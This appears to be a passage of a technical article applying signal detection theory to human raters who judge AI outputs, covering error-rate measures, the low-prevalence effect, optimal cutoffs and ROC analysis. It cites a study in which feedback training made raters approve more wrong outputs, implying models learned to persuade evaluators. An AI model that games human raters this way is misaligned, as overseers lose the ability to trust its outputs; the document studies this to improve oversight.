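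The error rate is one minus accuracy, so it has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues took the rise in their raters' error rate as a sign that training had weakened people's ability to evaluate outputs. The base rate is only a minor problem in that comparison because correctness hardly changed, but it would be a serious problem in comparing two models of very different quality.

Accuracy is nevertheless the usual measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen of the studies reported the accuracy of people's final decisions. Raees and Papangelis warn that this figure does not directly show whether people relied on the advice appropriately.

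Raw approval, the share of all outputs that raters approve, is pH + (1 − p)F. Developers often use it to estimate how good a model is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out how wrong that estimate can be in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their judges are language models, but the algebra is the same for human raters. With H at 0.90 and F at 0.30, wrongful approvals outnumber wrongful rejections when fewer than 75% of outputs are correct, so raw approval overstates correctness. When more than 75% are correct, the reverse is true and raw approval understates it.

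Raters whose approval rate exactly matches the share of outputs that are correct may still judge those outputs poorly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They may follow it only when it is right and make no mistakes. Or they may follow every wrong recommendation and half of the right ones, so that only a third of their decisions are correct.

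If H and F are known, one can recover the true share of correct outputs from the raw approval rate, A:

p = (A − F) / (H − F)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, with H and F estimated from a sample that has gold labels. Reusing those estimates for a new model is risky. Suppose that feedback training leaves correctness at 60% but raises F from 0.30 to 0.50. Raw approval rises from 66% to 74%, and the correction with the old rates gives an estimate of 73% correct, an apparent gain of 13 points even though correctness has not changed.

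*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse failure in real data. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology and mathematics questions, using other language models as judges. On biology, one judge's hit rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.38 for Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by this difference, a small difference magnifies any error in the estimated rates. In one comparison, using the same rates for both models reversed the result, and the confidence interval did not reveal the problem. Fiedler advises checking the rates separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

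### Which measure answers which question

A user who receives an approved output wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. The false-discovery rate measures this, but only for a mix of questions like the one in the test. If a user's questions are unusually hard, a smaller share of the outputs will be correct (a lower p), so the false-discovery rate will be higher than the published figure.

Someone designing a reward wants to know how often wrong outputs receive it, which is the false-positive rate. If an approved output earns one point and a rejected one earns nothing, a correct output earns H points on average and a wrong one earns F. For the improved model, the advantage of being correct shrinks from 0.60 to 0.40 of a point. The incentive to be right therefore weakens by a third, even though the false-discovery rate improves to 6%. The designer may also want the share of all outputs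 that are both wrong and approved, (1 − p)F, which is the share of the training data that rewards mistakes. It falls from 12% to 5%.

A researcher who asks how well raters discriminate needs both H and F, or d′.

### The same name for different rates

Published figures often leave the denominator unclear. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. The abstract says participants overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. This is a false-positive rate, because the body of the paper describes it as the share of incorrect answers that participants failed to identify. From the abstract alone, a reader could take it as a share of all the answers, or of the answers that participants accepted.

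In the same study, 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were incorrect. This is closer to a false-discovery rate, though people can prefer an answer while knowing that part of it is wrong. It does not conflict with the earlier figure, which is a share of the incorrect answers rather than the preferred ones.

In work on mathematics and programming, "false positive rate" sometimes means the false-discovery rate. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, scored Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics, with an automatic check of its final answers. They then read a sample of solutions to find those that reached the right answer by faulty or incomplete reasoning. Their "false positive rate" is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that had such reasoning. It was 8% overall and 30% on the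 hardest problems. Sound solutions are rarer on hard problems, which would raise the false-discovery rate even if the check approved the same share of faulty solutions.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a "false positive rate" of 60% for APPS, the source of the programming problems that Wen and colleagues used. The AlphaCode researchers picked 50 problems that a model had solved according to the tests, then examined one passing program for each. So 60% is the share of passing programs that were wrong. The tests may have passed a much smaller share of all the wrong programs. The model had 10,000 attempts at each problem, and when nearly all attempts are wrong, even a strict set of tests can produce a high false-discovery rate.

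The 60% therefore does not apply to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where raters judged one program per model for each problem. But some programs that passed every test, and so were labelled correct, were probably wrong. These programs affect the hit rate more directly than the false-positive rate, which covers only programs that failed at least one test. Raters may have found the wrong programs it leaves out especially convincing.

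Studies of AI advice also use different denominators to measure "over-reliance". *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of cases in which the user switches to the AI's advice, out of those where the advice was wrong and the user first disagreed with it. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix divides by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. If a user switches to wrong advice half the time and the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 disagreements, the first definition gives 50% and the second gives 10%. If the AI is wrong in 60 of them, the same behavior still gives 50% under the first definition but 30% under the second.

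Specialists disagree about the names. Colquhoun used "false discovery rate" in his 2014 paper and gave "false positive rate" as an alternative name for the same quantity. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, wrote that "false-positive rate" might have been the better choice because the other term was already used in research on multiple comparisons. The denominator is therefore a safer guide than the name to which quantity a paper reports.

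### Four counts to report

Authors can avoid most of this confusion by reporting four counts for each model or condition: correct outputs approved, correct outputs rejected, wrong outputs approved and wrong outputs rejected. Readers can calculate every measure above from these counts.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes as percentages. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right in 75% of trials. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each. Each group made 960 decisions, so the percentages can be converted to counts.

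| | Overall advice only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 488 | 557 |
| Correct advice rejected | 232 | 163 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 135 | 155 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 105 | 85 |
| *Hit rate* | 68% | 77% |
| *False-positive rate* | 56% | 65% |
| *False-discovery rate* | 22% | 22% |
| *Accuracy* | 62% | 67% |

With the fuller display, accuracy improved, the false-positive rate rose and the false-discovery rate stayed the same. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display made people agree with the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Based on the counts, if people kept the same hit and false-positive rates with a less reliable AI, the fuller display would reduce accuracy whenever the advice was right less than about 47% of the time. If the advice was right 25% of the time, accuracy would fall from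 50% to 46%.

Readers may not be able to make such checks from percentages alone. Kabir and colleagues collected 56 pairs of ratings, but no count out of 56 or fewer pairs gives their figure of 39.34%. They may have averaged over participants or counted some answers differently, but readers cannot tell which without the counts.

The table also needs a note on how the researchers chose the outputs. Many studies deliberately include equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, which helps in estimating H and F but makes the false-discovery rate reflect that chosen mix. In the balanced sample that Palod and colleagues used, 47% of the answers that people approved without seeing an explanation were wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time and the hit and false-positive rates stayed the same, 9% of the approved answers would be wrong.

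## Do raters miss more errors when errors become rare?

The examples above kept the false-positive rate fixed while the share of correct outputs changed. With real raters, the false-positive rate may change too. People who search images for targets, such as weapons in suitcases, miss a larger share of them when targets are rare than when they are common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If this effect also applies to people who check AI outputs, improving a model will raise the false-positive rate even if the remaining errors are no harder to spot.

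In this research the target is the signal, so a miss corresponds to approving a wrong output and a false alarm corresponds to rejecting a correct one. Researchers call people who seldom report a target "conservative", but a rater who seldom reports errors is lenient in approving outputs.

### How large is the effect?

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% (cited in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

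Radiologists also missed more cancers when cancers were rare, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a news report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, and radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The clinic and the test session also differed in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

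The frequency of each kind of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items and found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A rater could likewise be good at catching a model's usual mistakes and still miss an unusual one.

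The best summary of the laboratory work is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets on 40–60% of trials and one with targets on 1–30%. They report the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations of people's scores, so it is not on the same scale as d′ or c.

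| | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |

The negative sign for the criterion means that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, although their sensitivity barely differed. The shift in criterion grew by about 0.05 for each extra percentage point between the two target rates, and professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

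The size of the criterion effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect selective publication or real differences between the tasks. Caruso and colleagues also identified roughly 140 eligible effects but could obtain usable data for fewer than half.

The shift was 0.97 larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right than in studies without feedback (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86), probably because feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who classify one image at a time can even shift the other way, reporting more doubtful cases as targets. Searches without feedback have generally shown a weaker effect or none. Most people who check AI outputs seldom learn whether an approval was right, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them.

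### Moved cutoff, early stopping or lost sensitivity?

The meta-analysis suggests that people move their cutoff when targets become rare, but the miss and false alarm rates alone can't confirm this. People find fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms when they use a more cautious cutoff, but also when they give up searching sooner.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with how often targets appeared, while d′ and the time they took to find a target did not. They concluded that rarity separately affects how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target and how long the person searches before giving up. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the change in evidence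 as a different starting point, where people who expect few targets begin closer to "not a target" and so need more evidence to reach "target".

Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs when people cannot stop early. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022), people watched 35 disks that kept changing colour and pressed a key whenever one turned green. Each 15-minute session contained either 60 green disks or 10, and people missed a larger share when there were 10. They had no "absent" key, so a habit of pressing it cannot explain these misses either. Such habits do explain some misses in easy searches, where letting people correct their last answer can remove the effect.

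The evidence on sensitivity is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that two studies, one of cytologists and one of airport screeners, found higher d′ when the researchers inserted bursts of frequent targets. An earlier study with simulated baggage found that only the criterion changed. The average in the meta-analysis makes a large general loss of sensitivity unlikely, but one may still occur in some tasks.

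A rater who stops reading an AI's answer halfway through needs a reason to read on, because judging the first half more strictly will not reveal an error in the second half.

### The cutoff that maximizes accuracy

A rater who aims only to be right as often as possible should become more lenient when errors are rare, so this leniency is not necessarily careless.

Take the two equally wide bell curves from the first section and measure each impression, x, from the midpoint between them. Wrong outputs then centre on −d′/2 and correct ones on +d′/2. Dividing the height of the correct-output curve at x by the height of the wrong-output curve gives e^(d′x), the number of times more likely that impression is if the output is correct. Multiplying by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), gives the odds that this particular output is correct. The rater should approve when those odds exceed 1:

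e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p) > 1

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best cutoff:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half of the outputs are correct, the logarithm is zero and the best cutoff is the midpoint. As p rises, c becomes negative. For a rater with a d′ of 1.5, the results are as follows.

| Share of outputs correct | Best cutoff (c) | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Rater's accuracy |
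|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 80% | −0.92 | 95% | 57% | 85% |
| 90% | −1.46 | 99% | 76% | 91% |
| 95% | −1.96 | 99.7% | 89% | 95.2% |

The rater's ability is the same in every row, yet the false-positive rate rises from 23% to 89%. When 95% of outputs are correct, careful reading barely raises the score, since someone who approved everything unread would score 95.0%.

The effect is smaller for raters who discriminate better, because the shift in their criterion is inversely proportional to d′. A rater with a d′ of 3 should approve 7% of wrong outputs when half of all outputs are wrong, and 30% when 5% of all outputs are wrong.

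### When approving an error costs more

The formula above treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In most settings where people bother to check an AI's work, approving a faulty program or a wrong diagnosis does more harm than sending a good one back. If approving a wrong output costs K times as much as rejecting a correct one, the rater should demand odds of K to 1 before approving, and the best cutoff becomes:

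c = ln[K(1 − p)/p] / d′

The next table keeps d′ at 1.5 and considers 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong.

| Cost of approving an error (K) | Best cutoff (c) | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 44 of 50 | 3 of 950 |
| 5 | −0.89 | 28 of 50 | 48 of 950 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 19 of 50 | 113 of 950 |
| 19 | 0 | 11 of 50 | 215 of 950 |

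When K is 19, approving an error counts 19 times as much as rejecting a good output, which exactly offsets the rarity of errors and returns the cutoff to the midpoint. Compared with the first row, the rater catches 33 more errors but also rejects 212 more good outputs. An employer who wants that trade has to tell raters so and pay them accordingly, because a bonus for each correct verdict weights both kinds of mistake equally (K = 1).

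### A labelling contest with rare events

The closest field evidence comes from people who label data for AI systems. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran contests on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prize money by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that are usually rare.

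The platform treated two-thirds of the images as unlabelled, and 20% of these were blasts for every worker. Workers received immediate feedback on the other third, which had known answers, and their performance on these images determined the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of this third for some workers and 50% for others.

With the 20% stream, individual workers missed around 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. With the balanced stream, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though the unlabelled images were the same.

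Epping and colleagues present this as an effect of feedback, but the balanced stream changed other things too. Blasts made up 30% of all the images those workers saw, compared with 20% for the other workers. The prizes also depended only on the known images, so the best cutoff for winning money was the one suited to a 50% blast rate. Workers may have been responding to the feedback, the overall frequency of blasts or the prizes, and this design can't separate the three.

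Taking the middle of each range gives a d′ of about 1.5 and, in terms of approval, a c of −0.42. With 20% blasts, the cutoff that maximizes accuracy would be about −0.94, so these workers were lenient, but less than half as lenient as they would need to be to maximize accuracy. This estimate is rough because it uses averages across people, but it suggests that real raters may not reach the 89% in the table above.

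Adding more raters does not reliably reduce misses. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts missed 51% of the blasts. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting strengthens whichever answer most people give. When the proportion of blasts was less extreme, voting reduced both misses and false alarms.

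People respond to other features of AI errors besides their rarity. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They trained one AI on equal numbers of each disease and another mostly on dengue, but chose the cases so that both were wrong half the time. The experiment therefore varied the pattern of errors but not their frequency.

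| | AI trained on balanced data | AI trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Gave up a correct first answer after wrong advice | 42% | 25% |

People became stricter with the second AI, which kept suggesting a disease that the instructions had called very rare in Europe. They resisted more of its bad advice but also ignored nearly all of its good advice. Someone who notices that an AI's suggestions are lopsided may reject too many of them, even if the AI is no less accurate overall.

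### Leniency toward a more accurate AI

When an AI contradicts a person's own answer, the person can ask which of them is more likely to be right, instead of how common errors are. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) presents a signal detection model of whether the person takes the AI's advice in such cases. Taking correct advice is a hit, and taking wrong advice is a false positive.

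Let a be the person's accuracy alone and m the AI's. If their errors are independent and people never change an answer that the AI shares, the accuracy of the final decisions is:

am + a(1 − m)(1 − F) + (1 − a)mH

The three terms cover cases where both were right, where the person was right and resisted bad advice, and where the person was wrong and accepted good advice. When the advice is more accurate than the person (m > a), good advice to a person who is wrong is more common than bad advice to a person who is right, so accepting more advice tends to help. When the person is more accurate, accepting less advice helps.

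Berger and colleagues compared the model with ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. Several involved text, including judgments of news headlines and of whether hotel reviews were genuine. For the hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. Under the model's assumptions, the AI would be right in about 87% of the cases where it and a person disagreed.

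People were nevertheless reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them. Across the datasets, they adopted such advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only 0.43 and a strict criterion of +0.63. They settled about 52% of the disagreements correctly, whereas always deferring to the AI would have settled roughly 62% correctly.

But always deferring also means a false-positive rate of 100% in those cases. The researchers' proposed alternative has the same conflict. In it, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person breaks any tie. This method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. An organisation might therefore prefer it for maximizing accuracy but not for catching the AI's mistakes.

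### From images to text and code

None of these experiments varied how often an AI was wrong while people checked its text or programs, so applying the low-prevalence effect to rating AI outputs is an extrapolation. The argument from the optimal cutoff carries over best because it does not depend on what the rater looks at. Any rater who knows that a model is usually right, and who gains equally from every correct verdict, has a reason to be lenient.

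Early stopping should also carry over to rating AI outputs. A long answer could contain a mistake in many places, so a rater must decide when to stop looking. For programs, that includes deciding how many tests to write. A failed test is such strong evidence of an error that the rater's cutoff for rejecting the program hardly matters, but a rater who expects the program to work may never write the test that would fail.

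The details of visual search transfer less well. Participants usually know what they are looking for, such as a letter T among Ls, and recognise it once they look straight at it. Someone reading an argument about a long story may look straight at a false claim and find it convincing. Laboratory trials also last seconds, while the programming raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent about nine minutes on each program.

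Rarer errors do not explain the rise in approval that Wen and colleagues found, because training hardly changed the proportion of wrong outputs. But a false-positive rate measured when about half the outputs are wrong, as in their experiment, may underestimate the rate for a product whose outputs are wrong one time in twenty.

### Planted errors and other remedies

Many countries already require airports to use Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and notifies screeners when they have caught one. Its main purposes are training and monitoring, but planted targets might also keep people alert to real ones.

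Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding trials with planted targets helps people miss fewer rare targets. Students searched arrays of letters. In one experiment, two possible targets each appeared on 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with planted targets and feedback raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Another experiment suggested that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not produce it.

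Becker and colleagues take the stable false alarms in their experiments as a sign that planted targets improve discrimination, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If false alarms started at 1%, about their level in the first experiment, a cutoff shift large enough to explain the extra hits would raise them only to 1.8%, or about one more per person in the roughly 120 trials without a target. The eye-tracking data are more persuasive. People inspected about as many letters as before, but they looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

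When all the planted targets were of one kind, people became no better at finding the other kind. Planting only obvious errors might therefore teach raters to look only for those. Planted errors would have to resemble a model's real errors, including the subtle ones that are hardest to write.

Chen and Howe had less success with targets that looked more like their surroundings. They planted enough extra targets to raise the overall target rate from 4% to 44%, and told participants they were doing so. To keep the workload equal, they had one person view each real image instead of two, and reviewers checked the reports. For fuzzy disks that imitated tumours, hits rose, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Only 13 or 14 people served as first readers in each condition, and the reviewing procedure also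 changed, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But a model's wrong answers often resemble its right ones, so this warning is more relevant to rating AI outputs than the successes with more distinct targets.

Other remedies that reduce misses mostly increase false alarms too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that of seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers in mammograms when most people missed 20%. Those participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and d′ did not change significantly. When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still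 rose. Accurate feedback after every trial may make the problem worse, since it was associated with larger shifts in the meta-analysis.

Incentives work in the direction the cost formula predicts. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that paying more for rare targets helped people find them faster and more accurately, though frequency still influenced the search more than reward did. Appeals to motivation had less consistent results. In Kunar and colleagues' experiments, having people sign a pledge to do their best reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms, while stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers.

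An employer can also correct raters' answers afterwards. Epping and colleagues asked some workers for the probability that a cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. They then used images with known answers to fit a formula that stretches and shifts the probabilities to match how often blasts occurred. Correcting each worker's probabilities separately raised the individual miss rate to about 60% in the 20% stream. When the researchers averaged nine corrected judgments for each image and then corrected the average, the group missed about 9% of blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. Groups of nine workers who had answered only yes or no missed 28% of blasts.

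## Can one pair of rates separate discrimination from leniency?

One pair of rates can separate discrimination from leniency only if correct and wrong outputs vary equally on the rater's scale of evidence. Every d′ calculated so far from one hit rate and one false-positive rate depends on this assumption. If one kind of output varies more than the other, d′ changes when the rater becomes more lenient, even though the rater's ability to tell right from wrong stays the same.

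### Curves of unequal width

Let s be the standard deviation of the wrong outputs divided by that of the correct ones. As the cutoff moves from strict to lenient, z(H) and z(F) rise together along a straight line with slope s. Take a rater for whom that line is:

z(H) = 1 + s·z(F)

Subtracting z(F) from both sides gives d′ = 1 + (s − 1)·z(F). When s is 1, the last term vanishes and d′ is 1 at every cutoff. For any other s, d′ depends on how lenient the rater is.

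| False-positive rate | H if s = 0.8 | d′ if s = 0.8 | H if s = 1.25 | d′ if s = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 1.26 | 27% | 0.68 |
| 30% | 72% | 1.10 | 63% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 84% | 1.00 | 84% | 1.00 |

With s at 0.8, correct outputs vary more than wrong ones, and a rater who loosens their cutoff from the first row to the last seems to lose a fifth of their discrimination. With s at 1.25, wrong outputs vary more, and the same change of cutoff seems to improve discrimination by almost half. A researcher with one pair of rates can't tell that either change is false, because the pair gives only one point, and a line of any slope can pass through it.

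### Do wrong outputs vary more than correct ones?

Psychologists have measured s many times in memory tests, where people pick out the items they studied from a mixture of old and new ones. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace d_a* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 0.8, which means the studied items vary about 25% more than the new ones. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* (Whiteford, Goh and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the same average, 0.794, when 74 people judged whether a melody had changed. Individual slopes ranged from 0 to 1.57. Each person heard only 36 trials, and noise in so few judgments can flatten a fitted line, so the true average may be somewhat closer to 1.

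Those values are weak evidence about AI outputs. We might expect a slope above 1 for AI outputs because model errors range from blatant to subtle. One wrong program crashes on its first test, while another fails a single obscure case out of 34. Correct programs also vary in how easy they are to follow, but none contains a glaring mistake. There is less reason to expect a slope above 1 in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where an argument for the right answer can be as clumsy as one for the wrong answer.

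Training may also change s. If it removes most non-answers, as Zhou and colleagues found, the curve of wrong outputs would narrow, so a slope measured before training might not hold afterwards.

The size of the error in d′ depends on how far the cutoff moves. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. If leniency alone had caused that rise, d′ would have fallen by 0.12 with s at 0.8, or risen by 0.15 with s at 1.25.

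### Building a curve from confidence ratings

Measuring s requires at least two points on the line, and confidence ratings provide several with little extra work. Wen and colleagues' raters reported their confidence that an output was correct on a five-level scale. Suppose the rater from the first worked example, who approved 80 of 100 correct outputs and 30 of 100 wrong ones, had used the same scale. The counts below are invented.

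| Confidence that the output is correct | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46 | 10 |
| 75% | 34 | 20 |
| 50% | 11 | 15 |
| 25% | 7 | 20 |
| 0% | 2 | 35 |

Under the strictest rule, only ratings of 100% count as approvals, which gives 46 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones. Counting ratings of 75% as well gives the original 80 and 30. Lowering the threshold to 50% and then to 25% gives two more pairs. Including the last level would approve every output for any rater, so it adds no information.

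| Lowest rating counted as approval | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −1.28 | 1.18 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.52 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.13 | 1.47 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 2.05 | 0.39 | 1.67 |

Plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A rater who cannot tell right from wrong produces a diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, and better discrimination bows the curve toward the top left. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives the zROC, which is almost perfectly straight for these counts. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a slope of 1.29, so the wrong outputs vary about 29% more than the correct ones.

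All four rows come from the same rater's judgments, yet d′ rises from 1.18 to 1.67. The method uses only the order of the ratings, so it works even if the rater's confidence is badly calibrated.

### Two measures that use the whole curve

The area under the curve (AUC) is its simplest summary. Connecting the points, including the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.81. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In theory, AUC is also the proportion of times the rater would choose correctly if shown one output of each kind and asked which was correct.

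The other measure, d_a, is a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

d_a is the distance between the centres of the two curves, divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. When s is 1, it equals d′. At the rater's usual cutoff, the first factor is 0.87 and the second is 0.84 + 1.29 × 0.52, or about 1.52, so d_a is 1.32. Across the four cutoffs it stays between 1.30 and 1.35.

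If both distributions are normal, d_a and the area under the smooth ROC curve can each be calculated from the other, because d_a = √2·z(AUC). For this rater, the area under the smooth curve is 0.82, which is 0.01 more than the area under the straight segments.

The criterion needs a similar adjustment. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, used d_a together with a matching criterion:

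c_a = −√2·s / [(1 + s)·√(1 + s²)] · [z(H) + z(F)]

For this rater it is −0.15, hardly different from the ordinary c of −0.16.

Base rates and the seriousness of each kind of mistake determine which point on the curve a rater should choose, but they don't affect the area under it. Rotello and Chen (2016) argue this in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, part of a dispute about police lineups. For decades, researchers had compared lineup procedures by dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate. In the table above, that ratio falls from 4.6 to 1.5 as the rater becomes more lenient. A procedure that only made witnesses more cautious would therefore look more accurate. The ratio shows how much an identification should change the odds of guilt, but it is a poor measure of how well people discriminate.

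### Simulations that favour d_a

Nobody knows the true sensitivity of the people in a real experiment, so Levi and colleagues tested the measures on simulated people. Each simulated experiment had two conditions with identical evidence and different cutoffs. Any significant difference in sensitivity was therefore a false positive, and a sound measure should have produced one only 5% of the time. The researchers ran 10,000 experiments for each of 1,962 combinations of settings.

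When the normal curves had equal widths, d′ passed the test for false differences. When the widths were unequal (s = 0.8), it produced false differences in up to 100% of experiments, and the rate was higher in larger experiments. More data reduces random error but not this systematic error, so the false difference becomes easier to detect and will replicate reliably.

d′ can change even when sensitivity doesn't. In one of their examples, the first condition has a hit rate of 0.388 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and the second has rates of 0.789 and 0.244. Both points lie on the same ROC curve, which has a slope of 0.8 in z-coordinates, and d_a is 1.50 for both. But d′ falls from 1.77 to 1.50, which could be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity.

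For normal curves, d_a kept the rate of false differences close to 5% in most settings. The area under straight segments did not, and it gave false differences nearly every time when the cutoff moved by 0.7 standard deviations in experiments with 100 people and 256 trials per condition. Changing the cutoff moves the points along the curve, and the segments cut off more of the true area when the points bunch at one end.

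The case for d_a is less complete than the case against d′. One realistic simulation is enough to show that a measure can fail, but simulations support using a measure only for people who resemble the simulated ones. The simulated people all had the same two curves, and their confidence on one trial did not affect the next. When Levi and colleagues replaced the normal curves with rectangular ones, d_a usually produced too many false differences. When they assumed that people recollect some items outright and judge the rest by familiarity, its error rate was usually near 5% but reached about 16% in an extreme case. They have not tested how often d_a misses a real difference, so their advice that journals reject papers using single-pair measures seems premature.

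Fitting the slope also introduces error. Whiteford and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether the fitted line minimizes errors in z(H) or in z(F). In the simulations, d_a gave about 10% false differences with 100 people and only 64 trials per condition, because the individual slopes were too noisy. Levi and colleagues had to drop anyone whose ratings gave fewer than three usable points in either condition.

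Few studies of AI oversight collect that much data from each person. Palod and colleagues' participants judged eight answers each, far too few to estimate a slope for each person. When a fit fails, Trippas and colleagues suggest using a slope of 1 or the other participants' average slope. This may be acceptable for a few people, and they needed it for only 12 of 228 fits. But when Levi and colleagues gave everyone the same slope, false differences became more common in at least some settings.

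A payment scheme that rewards claims of full confidence, as Wen and colleagues' scheme did for programming, may also lead raters to use only the ends of the confidence scale, which leaves few points for fitting a curve.

Some comparisons can be made without knowing the slope. If the hit rate rises while the false-positive rate falls or stays the same, a change of cutoff cannot fully explain the difference. Taken at face value, the rates in Palod and colleagues' study fit this pattern for participants who saw the model's full reasoning, compared with those who saw no explanation.

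Knowing the direction of the error can also help interpret a change in d′. If wrong outputs vary more than correct ones, leniency raises d′, so a study that found raters more lenient and their d′ lower would have understated the loss of discrimination. If correct outputs vary more, leniency alone could have produced the lower d′.

### A game that made people suspicious

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes how separating discrimination from leniency, using signal detection analysis, cast doubt on the idea that people's beliefs affect how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Research on misinformation is a closer parallel to checking AI answers.

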